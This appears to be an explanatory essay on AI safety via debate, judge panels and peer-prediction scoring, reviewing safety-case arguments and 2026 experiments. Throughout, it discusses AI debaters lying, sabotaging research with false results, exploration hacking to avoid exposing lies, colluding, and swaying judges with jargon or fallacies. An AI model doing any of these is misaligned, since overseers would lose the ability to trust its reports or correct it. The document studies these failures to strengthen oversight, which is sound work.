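In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

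Their argument assumes that training has brought both debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other strategy. A developer can tell fairly easily that training has settled, because further training brings little improvement. But the debaters may have settled at a local equilibrium, where small changes don't help but a very different strategy would. If Bob has settled on 10% for every step and never tries anything else, the debate may look stable while Alice keeps earning 0.02 by lying.

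Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that training would reach the global equilibrium. Algorithms can solve Stackelberg games efficiently when the strategies fit in a table, but a language model's strategies don't. The researchers also say they have no good evidence that training won't get stuck.

They worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward because it doesn't want training to reinforce them. If Bob wanted Alice's lies to succeed, he could never try the estimates that would expose them. More training updates for Bob wouldn't help, because training can only reinforce what he tries. Kenton and colleagues likewise point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. They hope to begin with models that aren't yet inclined to collude and to train them so that they don't start.

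The safety case therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get robust ones.

A debater that has reached equilibrium may still behave differently once people start using it. Buhl and colleagues would therefore continue debate training during use, which also keeps Bob's knowledge of Alice up to date. Alice could still exploit a new habit between updates, so they limit the argument to settings where a few errors can't do serious harm.

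They also note that prover-estimator debate doesn't catch an Alice who uses a word in different senses in different sub-claims, which cross-examination can do. They hope future protocols will combine the two, but a combined protocol would also bring back the risk that an honest Alice's copies contradict one another.

One of their proposed tests for exploration hacking is to hold Alice's strategy fixed, train Bob further against her and see whether her payoff falls. In the ten-step example, if Bob learned to say 12%, her payoff would fall from 0.02 to zero, and the developer would know that the earlier equilibrium was false. If her payoff didn't fall, Bob might already have had the best reply, or he might still be avoiding it.

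## When debaters are unsure how the judge decides

Debaters have to predict the judge as well as each other. The proofs that debate favours honesty assume a judge who never errs, or human judgement that both sides can consult in advance. Real debaters have to guess how the judge will decide, and they may guess differently. If they do, both may prefer a debate in which nobody mentions the real flaw in an answer, even though only one of them can win.

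### Odds that don't add up to one

A debate with a single winner is zero-sum in wins and losses, whatever the debaters believe. But a debater chooses its arguments before it sees the verdict, so it acts on its own estimate of its chances of winning.

Suppose Bob has found a flaw in Alice's answer that only a careful judge would recognise. Bob thinks the judge is careful with probability $b$, and Alice thinks so with probability $a$. If Bob raises the flaw, he puts his chance of winning at $b$, and she puts hers at $1-a$. Together these come to

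$$b+(1-a)=1+(b-a),$$

which equals 1 only if they agree about the judge. With $b=0.9$ and $a=0.4$, Bob expects to win 90% of the time and Alice expects to win 60% of the time.

Opponents in court often disagree in this way. *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) models a plaintiff and a defendant who each overrate their chances with the judge. It defines their optimism as the amount by which the sum of their two estimates exceeds 1. The paper cites a 1983 arbitration experiment in which people gave their own offer a 68% chance of success on average, which makes the optimism $2\times 0.68-1=0.36$. It also cites a survey in which American lawyers with at least ten years' experience gave themselves a 63% chance of reaching a goal they had set for a case, but only 55% reached it.

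Private information can't explain the 68%. Two people with a common prior and different evidence may both expect to win a particular case, but their estimates would average 50% over many cases. Two copies of one AI model could show the same optimism if each tends to overrate whichever side it argues.

Uncertainty about how the judge decides weakens the usual argument for honesty. Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They reason that if Alice lies, Bob can refute her, and he will because he gains whatever she loses. Alice expects this, so she doesn't lie. But Bob will use a refutation only if he thinks the judge will accept it, and the threat of refutation deters Alice only if she believes that he thinks so.

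When the debaters agree on the odds, an argument that costs Alice 20 percentage points gains Bob 20, so what is worst for her is best for him. When they disagree, this no longer follows. Let $a=0.9$ and $b=0.2$, and suppose both think that a vaguer objection would win for Bob 30% of the time. Alice thinks the real flaw would cut her chance of winning to 10%, compared with 70% against the vaguer objection. Bob thinks the real flaw would give him only 20%, compared with 30%. Both therefore prefer the vaguer objection, without any collusion. (The results on how well zero-sum games withstand slight doubts don't cover this case, because they assume a common prior.)

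### A real flaw or a safe attack

The following example is an illustration, with invented numbers. Alice can give an honest answer to a medical question, that the data don't settle it, or claim falsely that a drug works. The false claim relies on a table that counts some patients twice. Bob reads her answer and, if it is false, chooses between two replies:

- He can press the real flaw. A careful judge will check the table and rule for Bob, but a careless judge will lose the thread and rule for Alice.
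- He can make a safe attack by complaining that the study is small and the answer overconfident. This wins 30% of the time before either judge.

If Alice answers honestly, she wins 60% of the time. If she makes her false claim and faces the safe attack, she wins 70% of the time, because judges in this example like definite answers.

Bob presses the flaw if he gives a careful judge a probability above 0.3. Alice is sure that the judge is careful, so she expects to lose if she lies and he presses the flaw. If she thinks he will play safe with probability $q$, a lie wins with probability $0.7q$, and she prefers it to honesty when

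$$0.7\,q>0.6, \qquad\text{that is, when } q>\tfrac{6}{7}\approx 0.86.$$

She therefore lies if she is at least 86% sure that Bob will play safe. Suppose that the judge is in fact careful:

| Whose belief is wrong | What Alice does | What Bob does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Answers honestly | Makes ordinary objections | The honest answer wins 60% of the time |
| Only Alice's: she is 90% sure that Bob will play safe, but he trusts the judge | Lies | Presses the flaw | The judge catches the lie |
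| Only Bob's: he gives a careful judge 20%, and Alice knows this | Lies | Plays safe | The lie wins 70% of the time |
| Bob's and Alice's: he gives a careful judge 20%, but she expects him to press any flaw | Answers honestly | Makes ordinary objections | The honest answer wins 60% of the time |

If Alice is wrong about Bob, she tells the lie, loses and has a reason to revise her opinion of him, so her mistake does little lasting harm. A mistake by Bob about the judge is worse, because the lie usually succeeds and his experience doesn't correct him. He expected the safe attack to win 30% of the time, and it does. He can only discover that the judge would have accepted the real flaw by pointing it out, so training can teach him this only if he sometimes tries arguments he expects to fail.

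Small doubts don't change what the debaters do here. Bob still presses the flaw if he is 95% sure that the judge is careful, or even 40% sure, and Alice stays honest if she thinks there is a 10% chance that he will play safe. In the electronic mail game, by contrast, a tiny chance of a lost message stops the players from acting together. Here, doubt changes a debater's behavior only when it crosses a threshold, which depends on how the judge treats everything else the debaters might say.

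A better safe attack raises Bob's threshold. If it won 80% of the time, he would have to be more than 80% sure that the judge was careful before pressing the flaw. The long criticisms in the training runs of Kenton and colleagues won even more often, and a critic who can win that way has hardly any reason to look for real flaws.

Alice is tempted to lie because of the ten-point gap between the false claim's 70% and the honest answer's 60%. If honest answers won 70% of the time, she would gain nothing by lying, however sure she was that Bob would play safe. Her decision also depends on how likely she thinks it is that the judge is careful. If she were only 80% sure of this, she would lie when she was at least 80% sure that Bob would play safe. If she were less than 40% sure, she would lie whatever she expected Bob to do.

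An overseer could reduce these disagreements by showing both debaters the same record of the judge's past verdicts. If the judge is an AI, Bob could even test objections on a copy of it before using them. He would then know that pointing out the double counting wins, which makes it safer to raise, but he would also learn which false objections win. A more predictable judge therefore helps only if it is also reasonably accurate.

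### Judges who can be swayed

If the judge really is careless, Bob is right to play safe, and Alice's lie succeeds even though nobody is mistaken about anyone, so agreement about the judge doesn't help. An overseer can fairly easily deal with random carelessness by asking several times and taking the majority view, but repetition doesn't fix systematic error, where judges tend to get the same questions wrong in the same direction.

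Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured one source of systematic error. They had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement, by placing favourable information where it would anchor the reader's view, adding length, using professional jargon or inserting logical fallacies. They left the other side's arguments unchanged. This produced 68 debates, including one for each story that used none of these tactics.

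Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, for a small bonus if they were right. On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the groups were too small to establish an effect for any single tactic.

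The 8.6 points may overstate what such tactics usually achieve, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The figure may also understate what a trained debater could achieve, because the researchers told the models which tactics to use, and a debater trained against human judges for thousands of rounds might find better ones.

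Only 30% of readers correctly identified the side that was using a tactic. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Readers who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Directing judges toward such evidence might help, although people who focus on it may simply be better judges.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories and the order was fixed within each, so the difference could come from the stories themselves.

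An honest debater can also use jargon and length, and the effects may roughly cancel out if both sides use them equally well. They do the most damage when only the liar uses them. Each debater therefore has to guess how much style sways the judge and whether the other side will rely on it.

### Letting the critic overrule some answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes that debates should allow for human errors whose location nobody knows. The proposal starts from a procedure that would reach a safe answer if people answered all its questions correctly. It then assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. More exactly, if $\mu$ is a probability distribution over questions and $H(x)$ is the human answer to question $x$, then

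$$P_{x\sim\mu}\big(H(x)\text{ is wrong}\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may also choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$, and replace the human answer with any other answer whenever the debate reaches one of them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any such set.

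Suppose a claim stands if a majority of 600 papers, at least 301, support it. If $\mu$ gives each paper equal weight and $\varepsilon$ is 5%, Bob can change up to 30 answers. Only 280 papers support the claim, but human readers misread another 25 as supporting it. Alice would win an ordinary debate with 305 papers, but here Bob can correct the 25 errors, so she loses.

This protection can make Alice lose when she is right, because Bob may also change correct answers. If 320 papers really support the claim, he can reduce the count to 290, and she loses. She is safe only if at least 331 papers support it. With 400, for example, he can reduce the count only to 370, and she still wins.

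This rule would also fix Bob's mistake in the drug example. If the question about the double counting was in his set, he could answer it himself and win with either judge, so he would no longer need to guess whether the judge was careful. He would still have to find the flaw and use his limited number of replacements well.

Choosing $\mu$ is hard because it could describe either the questions people normally face or the questions trained debaters put to them, and Irving warns that these can be very different. If people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, debaters might steer every debate into that 1%. An overseer can observe which questions come up in debates, but she would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

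Bob's set of questions is also far too large to write down, so Irving suggests taking a snapshot of Bob before the debate begins. This copy, called Cliff, decides whether Bob may replace the answer to any given question. The overseer resets Cliff after every question and tests him on random questions from $\mu$ to check that he doesn't claim too many. Irving expects Alice and Bob to know how Cliff will reply because they both develop from the same snapshot. This is a strong assumption about shared knowledge, much like assuming in cross-examination that a debater can predict its own copies. Cliff would also have to work out in advance which questions to claim, and this could be very hard.

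In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could decide what $\varepsilon$ should be. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. But many of the questions that matter have no known right answers to compare with people's answers, so an experiment can't measure the error rate on them.

Wei Dai also doubted that enough true conclusions would have arguments that survive the rule. Suppose the debate is about whether a computer program will ever stop running, the judge is always right about such questions, and $\mu$ gives all programs equal weight. The programs relevant to this one are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can replace every answer about them. Alice can then win only if she can prove her case without the judge.

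Irving suggested two approaches to $\varepsilon$. For some questions, a team of experts with plenty of time can give better answers than the usual judges. If $\mu$ is known, comparing the two sets of answers gives some idea of the error rate. Otherwise, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it slightly. He conceded that this "isn't amazing".

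Neither reply fully answers the objection. If experts rechecked 300 random answers and found no mistakes, the overseer could be 95% confident that the usual judges make errors the experts can spot on fewer than 1% of questions, but she would learn nothing about errors the experts share. Developers can raise $\varepsilon$ until progress stops to find out how much protection is possible, but it may be less than they need.

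Irving's model treats a person's answer as depending only on the question, but Liu and colleagues changed people's verdicts on the detective stories by changing the wording while keeping the evidence the same. If the wording counts as part of the question, then the debaters help to choose $\mu$, and an error rate measured on plainly worded questions would be too low.

### What the 2026 experiments measured

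Two other experiments from 2026 tested whether debate makes judges more accurate in practice. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one claim in a pair, speaking at the same time for three turns of up to 100 words.

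The researchers recruited 507 people online as judges and divided them among five conditions, including group discussions. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably reject a true claim about how the United States restricted them. Judges chose between two claims, read one debate and then chose again.

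Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. In the comparison condition, a single AI system argued for one claim and answered the judge's questions, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore corrected more errors than it caused. But based on the percentages, the debate condition had only about 90 judges. They also started below chance, so guessing at random would have raised their accuracy to 50%.

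Judges were right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and group conditions, 61.3% of verdicts after a debate were right, compared with 75% of those in which judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only about 28% of the verdicts had confidence ratings that high.

Debate helped some AI judges and hurt others. When the prompt didn't tell the judges what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (not quite statistically significant) and that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the prompt gave the judges a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Carro and colleagues suspect that the models already knew most of the facts from training, which left little for a debate to add. A model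 told to hold a false belief may also have been following its instructions rather than resisting the arguments.

Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check. They scored each judge on how well it identified both right and wrong answers, first when only the proposer argued and then when a critic argued as well. They also read samples of the judges' reasoning to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

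| Debater and judge | Change in score with a critic (points) | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
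| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The drop for gpt-oss-20B shows how a debater could misjudge its judge. A critic that had watched this judge work without a critic would think it checked most answers, but the judge mostly stopped checking once a critic spoke. How carefully a judge checks can also change during training. In the runs by Kenton and colleagues without a critic, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the solver learned to influence it, even though the judge model never changed.

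Rebuttals help some judges. When Kenton and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning before it answered, bluffing critics easily swayed it. When the solver could reply to the critic, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and the solver became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they didn't train their debaters, and one criticism was enough in the pairings where debate helped.

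These experiments measure how accurate judges are, but none varies what the debaters believe about the judge or each other. Carro and colleagues hid the judges' prior beliefs from the debaters and assigned the sides, so no debater could decide whether to lie. Elasky and colleagues let debaters choose their positions, but they compared models and formats rather than what debaters expected.

A researcher could add the missing comparison by letting Alice choose which claim to defend and telling Bob, truthfully or not, that the judge ignores technical objections. In some debates, Alice would also learn what Bob had been told. If the drug example is a good guide, misleading Bob would make him withhold real flaws, but Alice would lie more often only if she believed he had been misled. If she was wrong about that, she would lie and usually lose.

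## Panels of judges and payment for agreement

An overseer who doesn't want to rely on one judge can ask several and combine their verdicts. Whether the judges have to think about one another depends on what she pays them for or, if they are AI systems, what their training rewards.

| Panel | What a judge earns | What the judge has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Independent votes | A reward for being right, or a fixed fee | Only the truth |
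| Payment for matching | A reward for voting with the majority | How the others will vote |
| Peer scoring | A score for how well its report fits the others' reports | How the others will report |

Suppose a judge is 70% sure that an answer is wrong. On a panel of independent votes, it should vote "wrong" however it expects the other judges to vote. If it is rewarded for matching the majority, it should vote "right" whenever it expects most of the others to vote "right". Peer scoring uses a formula under which a judge does best by reporting truthfully, but only if it expects the others to be truthful too.

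Even when judges vote independently, a judge that aims to improve the panel's decision rather than its own score has to consider how the others might vote. Its vote changes the decision only when the others are evenly split, and an even split is evidence about the answer.

### How much nine votes are worth

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each judge is right more often than not and the judges make their mistakes independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. AI judges often make the same mistakes. Let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same questions. A panel of $n$ judges then carries about as much information as

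$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. However many judges the overseer adds, this number never exceeds $1/\rho$.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two similar data sets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their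 errors were independent.

This test counts an answer as wrong if it disagrees with the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be defensible readings. Newer models have also replaced several of the nine.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent judges on questions with clearer answers. Each judge picked the better of two responses. The table compares four panels on the same 400 questions. The open-weight models are small and anyone can download them. The three leading models are GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

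| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 leading models | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those 3 and 3 Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three independent judges who were each right 92% of the time would produce a correct majority 98% of the time. A majority of the three leading models was right only 93.3% of the time, because all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, since the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among the Gemini models.

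Adding weaker judges made the panel's errors less correlated, but the mixed panel didn't beat the three best models on these questions. On a second set, about safety, the leading models were less accurate and the mixed panel did best, at 71.3% against 68.0%. A panel's equivalent number of independent judges measures how much noise averaging removes, so it doesn't by itself predict how often the majority will be right.

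Shared errors also mislead an overseer who counts votes. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 questions with ten votes on each and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one set of responses to another. On one type of question, they found a significant preference in 79% of samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they treated each question as a single observation.

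### Judges who talk before they vote

In the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, when groups of people voted after reading a debate, the majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only about 72 groups. In the groups that discussed the debate afterward, individual accuracy did not improve, going from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it.

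For the AI panels, the researchers prompted some judges with a true general belief about the topic and others with a false one, so that one side had a majority of one. Half the panels had a false majority, which kept accuracy near 50%. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted, their accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% with a debate, which isn't a significant change. Requiring the copies to discuss the question and reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels that started with a majority for the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

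The judges tended to adopt the majority's answer, whether or not it was right. When the rules required a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and judges in the majority 5% of the time. Without that rule, the figures were 25% and 8%. In these panels of three copies, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time.

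Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models did better. Minority judges corrected a wrong answer 27.8% of the time and gave up a right one 11.1% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the judges in these panels also had different demographic personas, so the improvement may not be due to the mix of models. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy under any of the rules.

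These judges moved toward the majority even though nobody paid them to agree. An overseer who wants independent votes therefore has to collect them before the judges see one another's answers.

### Paying judges to match the majority

Paying for a match makes conformity the judge's best policy, and it works worst for the flaws that are hardest to find. Suppose nine judges review a program and each earns a reward for voting with the majority. Ruth has found a flaw and knows how likely the others are to find it. If everyone else votes honestly, her chances of being in the majority are:

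| How often each other judge finds the flaw | If Ruth reports it | If Ruth keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 99% | 6% |
| 30% of the time | 19% | 94% |

She reports the obvious flaw and hides the subtle one, although the subtle one is the reason for having nine judges.

With two judges, the electronic mail game gives an even worse result. Ruth and Sam decide whether a company should release an AI system, and the company holds it back only if both vote to block. Each judge earns 1 if both block a flawed system or both approve a sound one. If only one judge votes to block, the company treats the vote as a false alarm and takes 2 from that judge. Judges earn nothing in all other cases. Suppose 40% of systems are flawed and Ruth's software always detects the flaw. It then sends a warning to Sam's software, and the two programs automatically acknowledge each other's messages. Each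 message has a 1% chance of being lost.

These are the payoffs and probabilities of the mail game, in which an unanswered message raises enough doubt to stop both players from acting. When a system has a flaw, both judges know of it 99% of the time, yet the company releases every flawed system.

Rewarding judges for matching votes fails in the same way, even without a fine. If Ruth and Sam each earn 1 when their votes match and nothing when they differ, a judge should block only when at least 50% sure that the other will. After the first warning, Ruth can be at most 49.75% sure that Sam has received it. If she approves systems she knows are sound, the same reasoning as before shows that neither judge ever blocks a flawed one.

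A small bonus for agreeing to block repairs this version. If agreeing to block pays 1.02 and agreeing to approve still pays 1, Ruth expects $0.4975\times 1.02\approx 0.507$ from blocking and 0.5025 from approving. There is then an equilibrium in which both judges block once the first warning arrives. However, the bonus also makes blocking every system, flawed or not, the equilibrium that pays the judges most.

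Several features of a real panel would remove the problem without a bonus:

- The company could reward each judge for its own accuracy once the truth comes out. Ruth would then block a flawed system whatever she thought of Sam.
- One vote could be enough to block, with no fine for blocking alone. The price is more false alarms. If nine judges each object to 5% of sound systems, and do so independently, the panel blocks 37% of them.
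- The company could send one notice to both judges at once, or let Ruth's warning go out without acknowledgements. As in the capped version of the mail game, a missing reply then wouldn't raise any doubt.
- The judges could inspect the system separately and exchange no messages. If each finds 80% of flaws, a judge who has found one is sure enough of the other to block, which requires a confidence of two thirds.

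When judges on a panel can't exchange messages, correlated errors make it easier for them to act together. Suppose each judge finds 60% of flaws and Ruth has found one. If the judges' errors are independent, she is only 60% sure that Sam found it too, so she doesn't risk blocking. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, as those of the three leading models did, her confidence rises to $0.6+0.56\times 0.4\approx 0.82$, and she blocks. However, the overseer learns less when similar judges block together.

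Most current panels of AI judges vote once without exchanging messages, so the exact mail game doesn't arise. The game becomes more relevant when developers let agents confer or when training penalises judges for objections that nobody else supports.

### A score based on what the others report

Peer scoring still rewards judges for fitting in with the others but tries not to penalize an unusual finding. The overseer compares the other judges' reports with what a judge who had really seen the reported evidence would have expected them to report. Ruth's report of a subtle flaw can earn a good score even if few others report it, because a judge who finds a subtle flaw should expect most of the others to miss it.

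Bergemann and colleagues describe a version in which the designer knows what each type of agent believes about the other agents' types. With two agents, let $\beta_t(k)$ be the probability that type $t$ gives to the other agent being type $k$. The scheme requires a separation condition: any two types that an agent might have must hold different beliefs about the other agent. An agent who reports type $r$, when the other reports type $s$, receives

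$$\Lambda\Big[2\beta_r(s)-\sum_k \beta_r(k)^2\Big],$$

where $\Lambda$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. If the other agent is honest, an agent of type $t$ who reports $r$ loses, on average,

$$\Lambda\sum_k\big(\beta_t(k)-\beta_r(k)\big)^2$$

compared with telling the truth. The separation condition guarantees that this loss is above zero for every lie.

The agents may also want to influence what happens afterwards. The designer therefore subtracts from each agent's reward whatever its reported type would gain from the action she wants, and puts an infinite penalty on every other action. If $\Lambda$ is large enough, she can make honesty and obedience an equilibrium for any rule that the agents can carry out. Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards for AI agents are free and have no upper limit, and present the scheme as a benchmark.

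Their example has two states and two types, and it fits a pair of safety tests. A system is sound or flawed with equal probability, and each of two agents runs one test on it. If the system is sound, both tests pass. If it is flawed, exactly one test fails, and either agent is equally likely to get the failure. Call an agent whose test passes type H and one whose test fails type L. Type H gives probability 2/3 to the other being type H. Type L is certain of it. With $\Lambda=1$, the scores are:

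| | The other reports H | The other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| An agent reports L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, a type H agent expects $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac79+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac19=\tfrac59$ from reporting H and $\tfrac23-\tfrac13=\tfrac13$ from reporting L. A type L agent expects 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Each gains 2/9 by telling the truth. Both agents want the system to go ahead regardless, but the rest of the reward cancels this incentive. The overseer therefore learns whether the system is sound and gets the action she wants every time.

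### How much doubt the score can bear

An agent's best report depends on how likely it thinks the other is to report H. Call this probability $x$. Reporting H pays $\tfrac19+\tfrac23x$ on average and reporting L pays $2x-1$, so reporting H is better when

$$\tfrac19+\tfrac23x>2x-1,\qquad\text{that is, when } x<\tfrac56.$$

Type H should have $x=2/3$ and type L should have $x=1$. Each can therefore be wrong by up to one sixth, or nearly 17 percentage points, before lying becomes worthwhile. Unlike the judges in the mail game, these agents don't change their reports over a small doubt about each other.

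The limit of 5/6 is halfway between the two types' beliefs because, with a quadratic score, an agent does best to report the type whose beliefs are closest to its own. If the two types gave probabilities of 0.70 and 0.71, an error of half a percentage point would be enough to make an agent lie. The score would also have to be very large. If an agent can gain up to 1 outside the score by lying, $\Lambda$ must be at least 1 divided by the squared distance between the two types' beliefs. In this example, that minimum is 5,000.

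The example also has equilibria in which the reports give the overseer no information. Suppose one agent always reports H and the other always reports L, whatever their test results. The first agent earns 1/9 and would get −1 by switching to L. The second earns 1 and would get 7/9 by switching to H, so neither gains by switching. The overseer always sees one H and one L, concludes that the system is flawed and stops it every time, which is right half the time.

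In the honest equilibrium each agent earns 2/3 on average, so the agent who always reports L in the useless equilibrium prefers that one. In a third equilibrium, both agents ignore their tests and report H at random with probability 5/6. Each again earns exactly 2/3 on average, so the score gives them no reason to prefer honesty. The formula rules out the simplest kind of collusion, in which everyone always gives the same report. If both always reported H, for instance, either could gain by switching to L.

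Bergemann and colleagues claim only that honesty is one equilibrium, and they leave robust full implementation to future work. An overseer can't use their theorem to predict which equilibrium trained agents will reach.

The separation condition fails if the agents' information is independent, because every type then has the same beliefs about the other agents, so their scores can't be used to distinguish between them. Peer scoring therefore requires correlated information, whereas majority voting works best when errors are independent. The condition also fails if an honest judge and one who secretly wants every system released hold the same beliefs about their colleagues, in which case an overseer can't use the scores to tell them apart.

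Shared mistakes are a further problem, because reports from two judges who overlook the same flaws match each other as well as accurate reports do. The designer would also have to know how similar the judges are. In the two-test example, if she believes that a type H judge assigns probability 2/3 to the other judge also being type H, but the true figure is 0.9, the type H judge does better by reporting L.

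### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, replace the designer's knowledge of these beliefs with the estimates of another model, the expert. Several models answer the same question. The expert estimates how likely one model's answer, $A_t$, is with and without having read another model's answer, $A_s$. The model that wrote $A_s$ receives

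$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t).$$

If reading $A_s$ raises the expert's probability for $A_t$ from 20% to 40%, the score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The idea is that a model that understands a problem can help the expert predict other models' answers, including their mistakes.

The main theorem assumes that all the models and the expert share a prior about how the answers relate. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. This improves on the two-test example, where the agent who always reported L preferred a useless equilibrium to the honest one. But the theorem also assumes that each model can choose only how to transform its own private answer, so it doesn't cover models that coordinate using other information they share.

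A second theorem replaces the shared prior with priors drawn at random from one population. Honesty is then almost an equilibrium if there are enough models and experts, but the numbers required can be large. Suppose there are four possible answers, the constants that measure how far beliefs vary add up to 2, and the overseer accepts a gain from lying of up to 0.1 and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. The theorem then requires about 1,500 models and as many experts.

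Qiu and colleagues used only four copies of Llama-3.1-8B in their experiments and told one of them to deceive. Their expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as each copy. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. The researchers also trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it again on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer scores restored most of the lost accuracy. The small expert's scores worked better for this retraining than the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

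Peer prediction was most resistant to deception when the expert was much weaker than the models it assessed. It still worked when those models were more than 100 times the expert's size, while ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. A weak expert can't solve the problem alone, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one misleads it badly. Both effects shrink with a strong expert, which can already roughly predict the answer.

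Strong experts can make the scores misleading. Across models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. With an ordinary judge of 7 billion parameters, it was 0.24. Such correlations are low partly because an answer is either right or wrong. When Qiu and colleagues averaged the results by subject, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, almost zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

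Whether honest answers scored better than deceptive ones also depended on how many models were deceptive. With an expert of 7 billion parameters and four models, honest answers scored better if one model was deceptive, but worse if two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Most of the deception came from prompting models to mislead, though the method also worked against one model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training. None of the experiments tested a group of capable models that were trying to collude.

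### Judges who have to pay to learn the truth

The judges discussed so far already had their evidence. In practice, judges have to look for it, which takes a person's time or an AI system's computation, and some AI judges stop checking when they can rely on someone else's word. Pei and Strulovici study two agents who each decide in secret whether to make the effort to learn the truth. To deal with each agent's doubts about the other, their basic scheme pays more for one kind of agreement than for the other, and the difference depends on how much effort checking takes.

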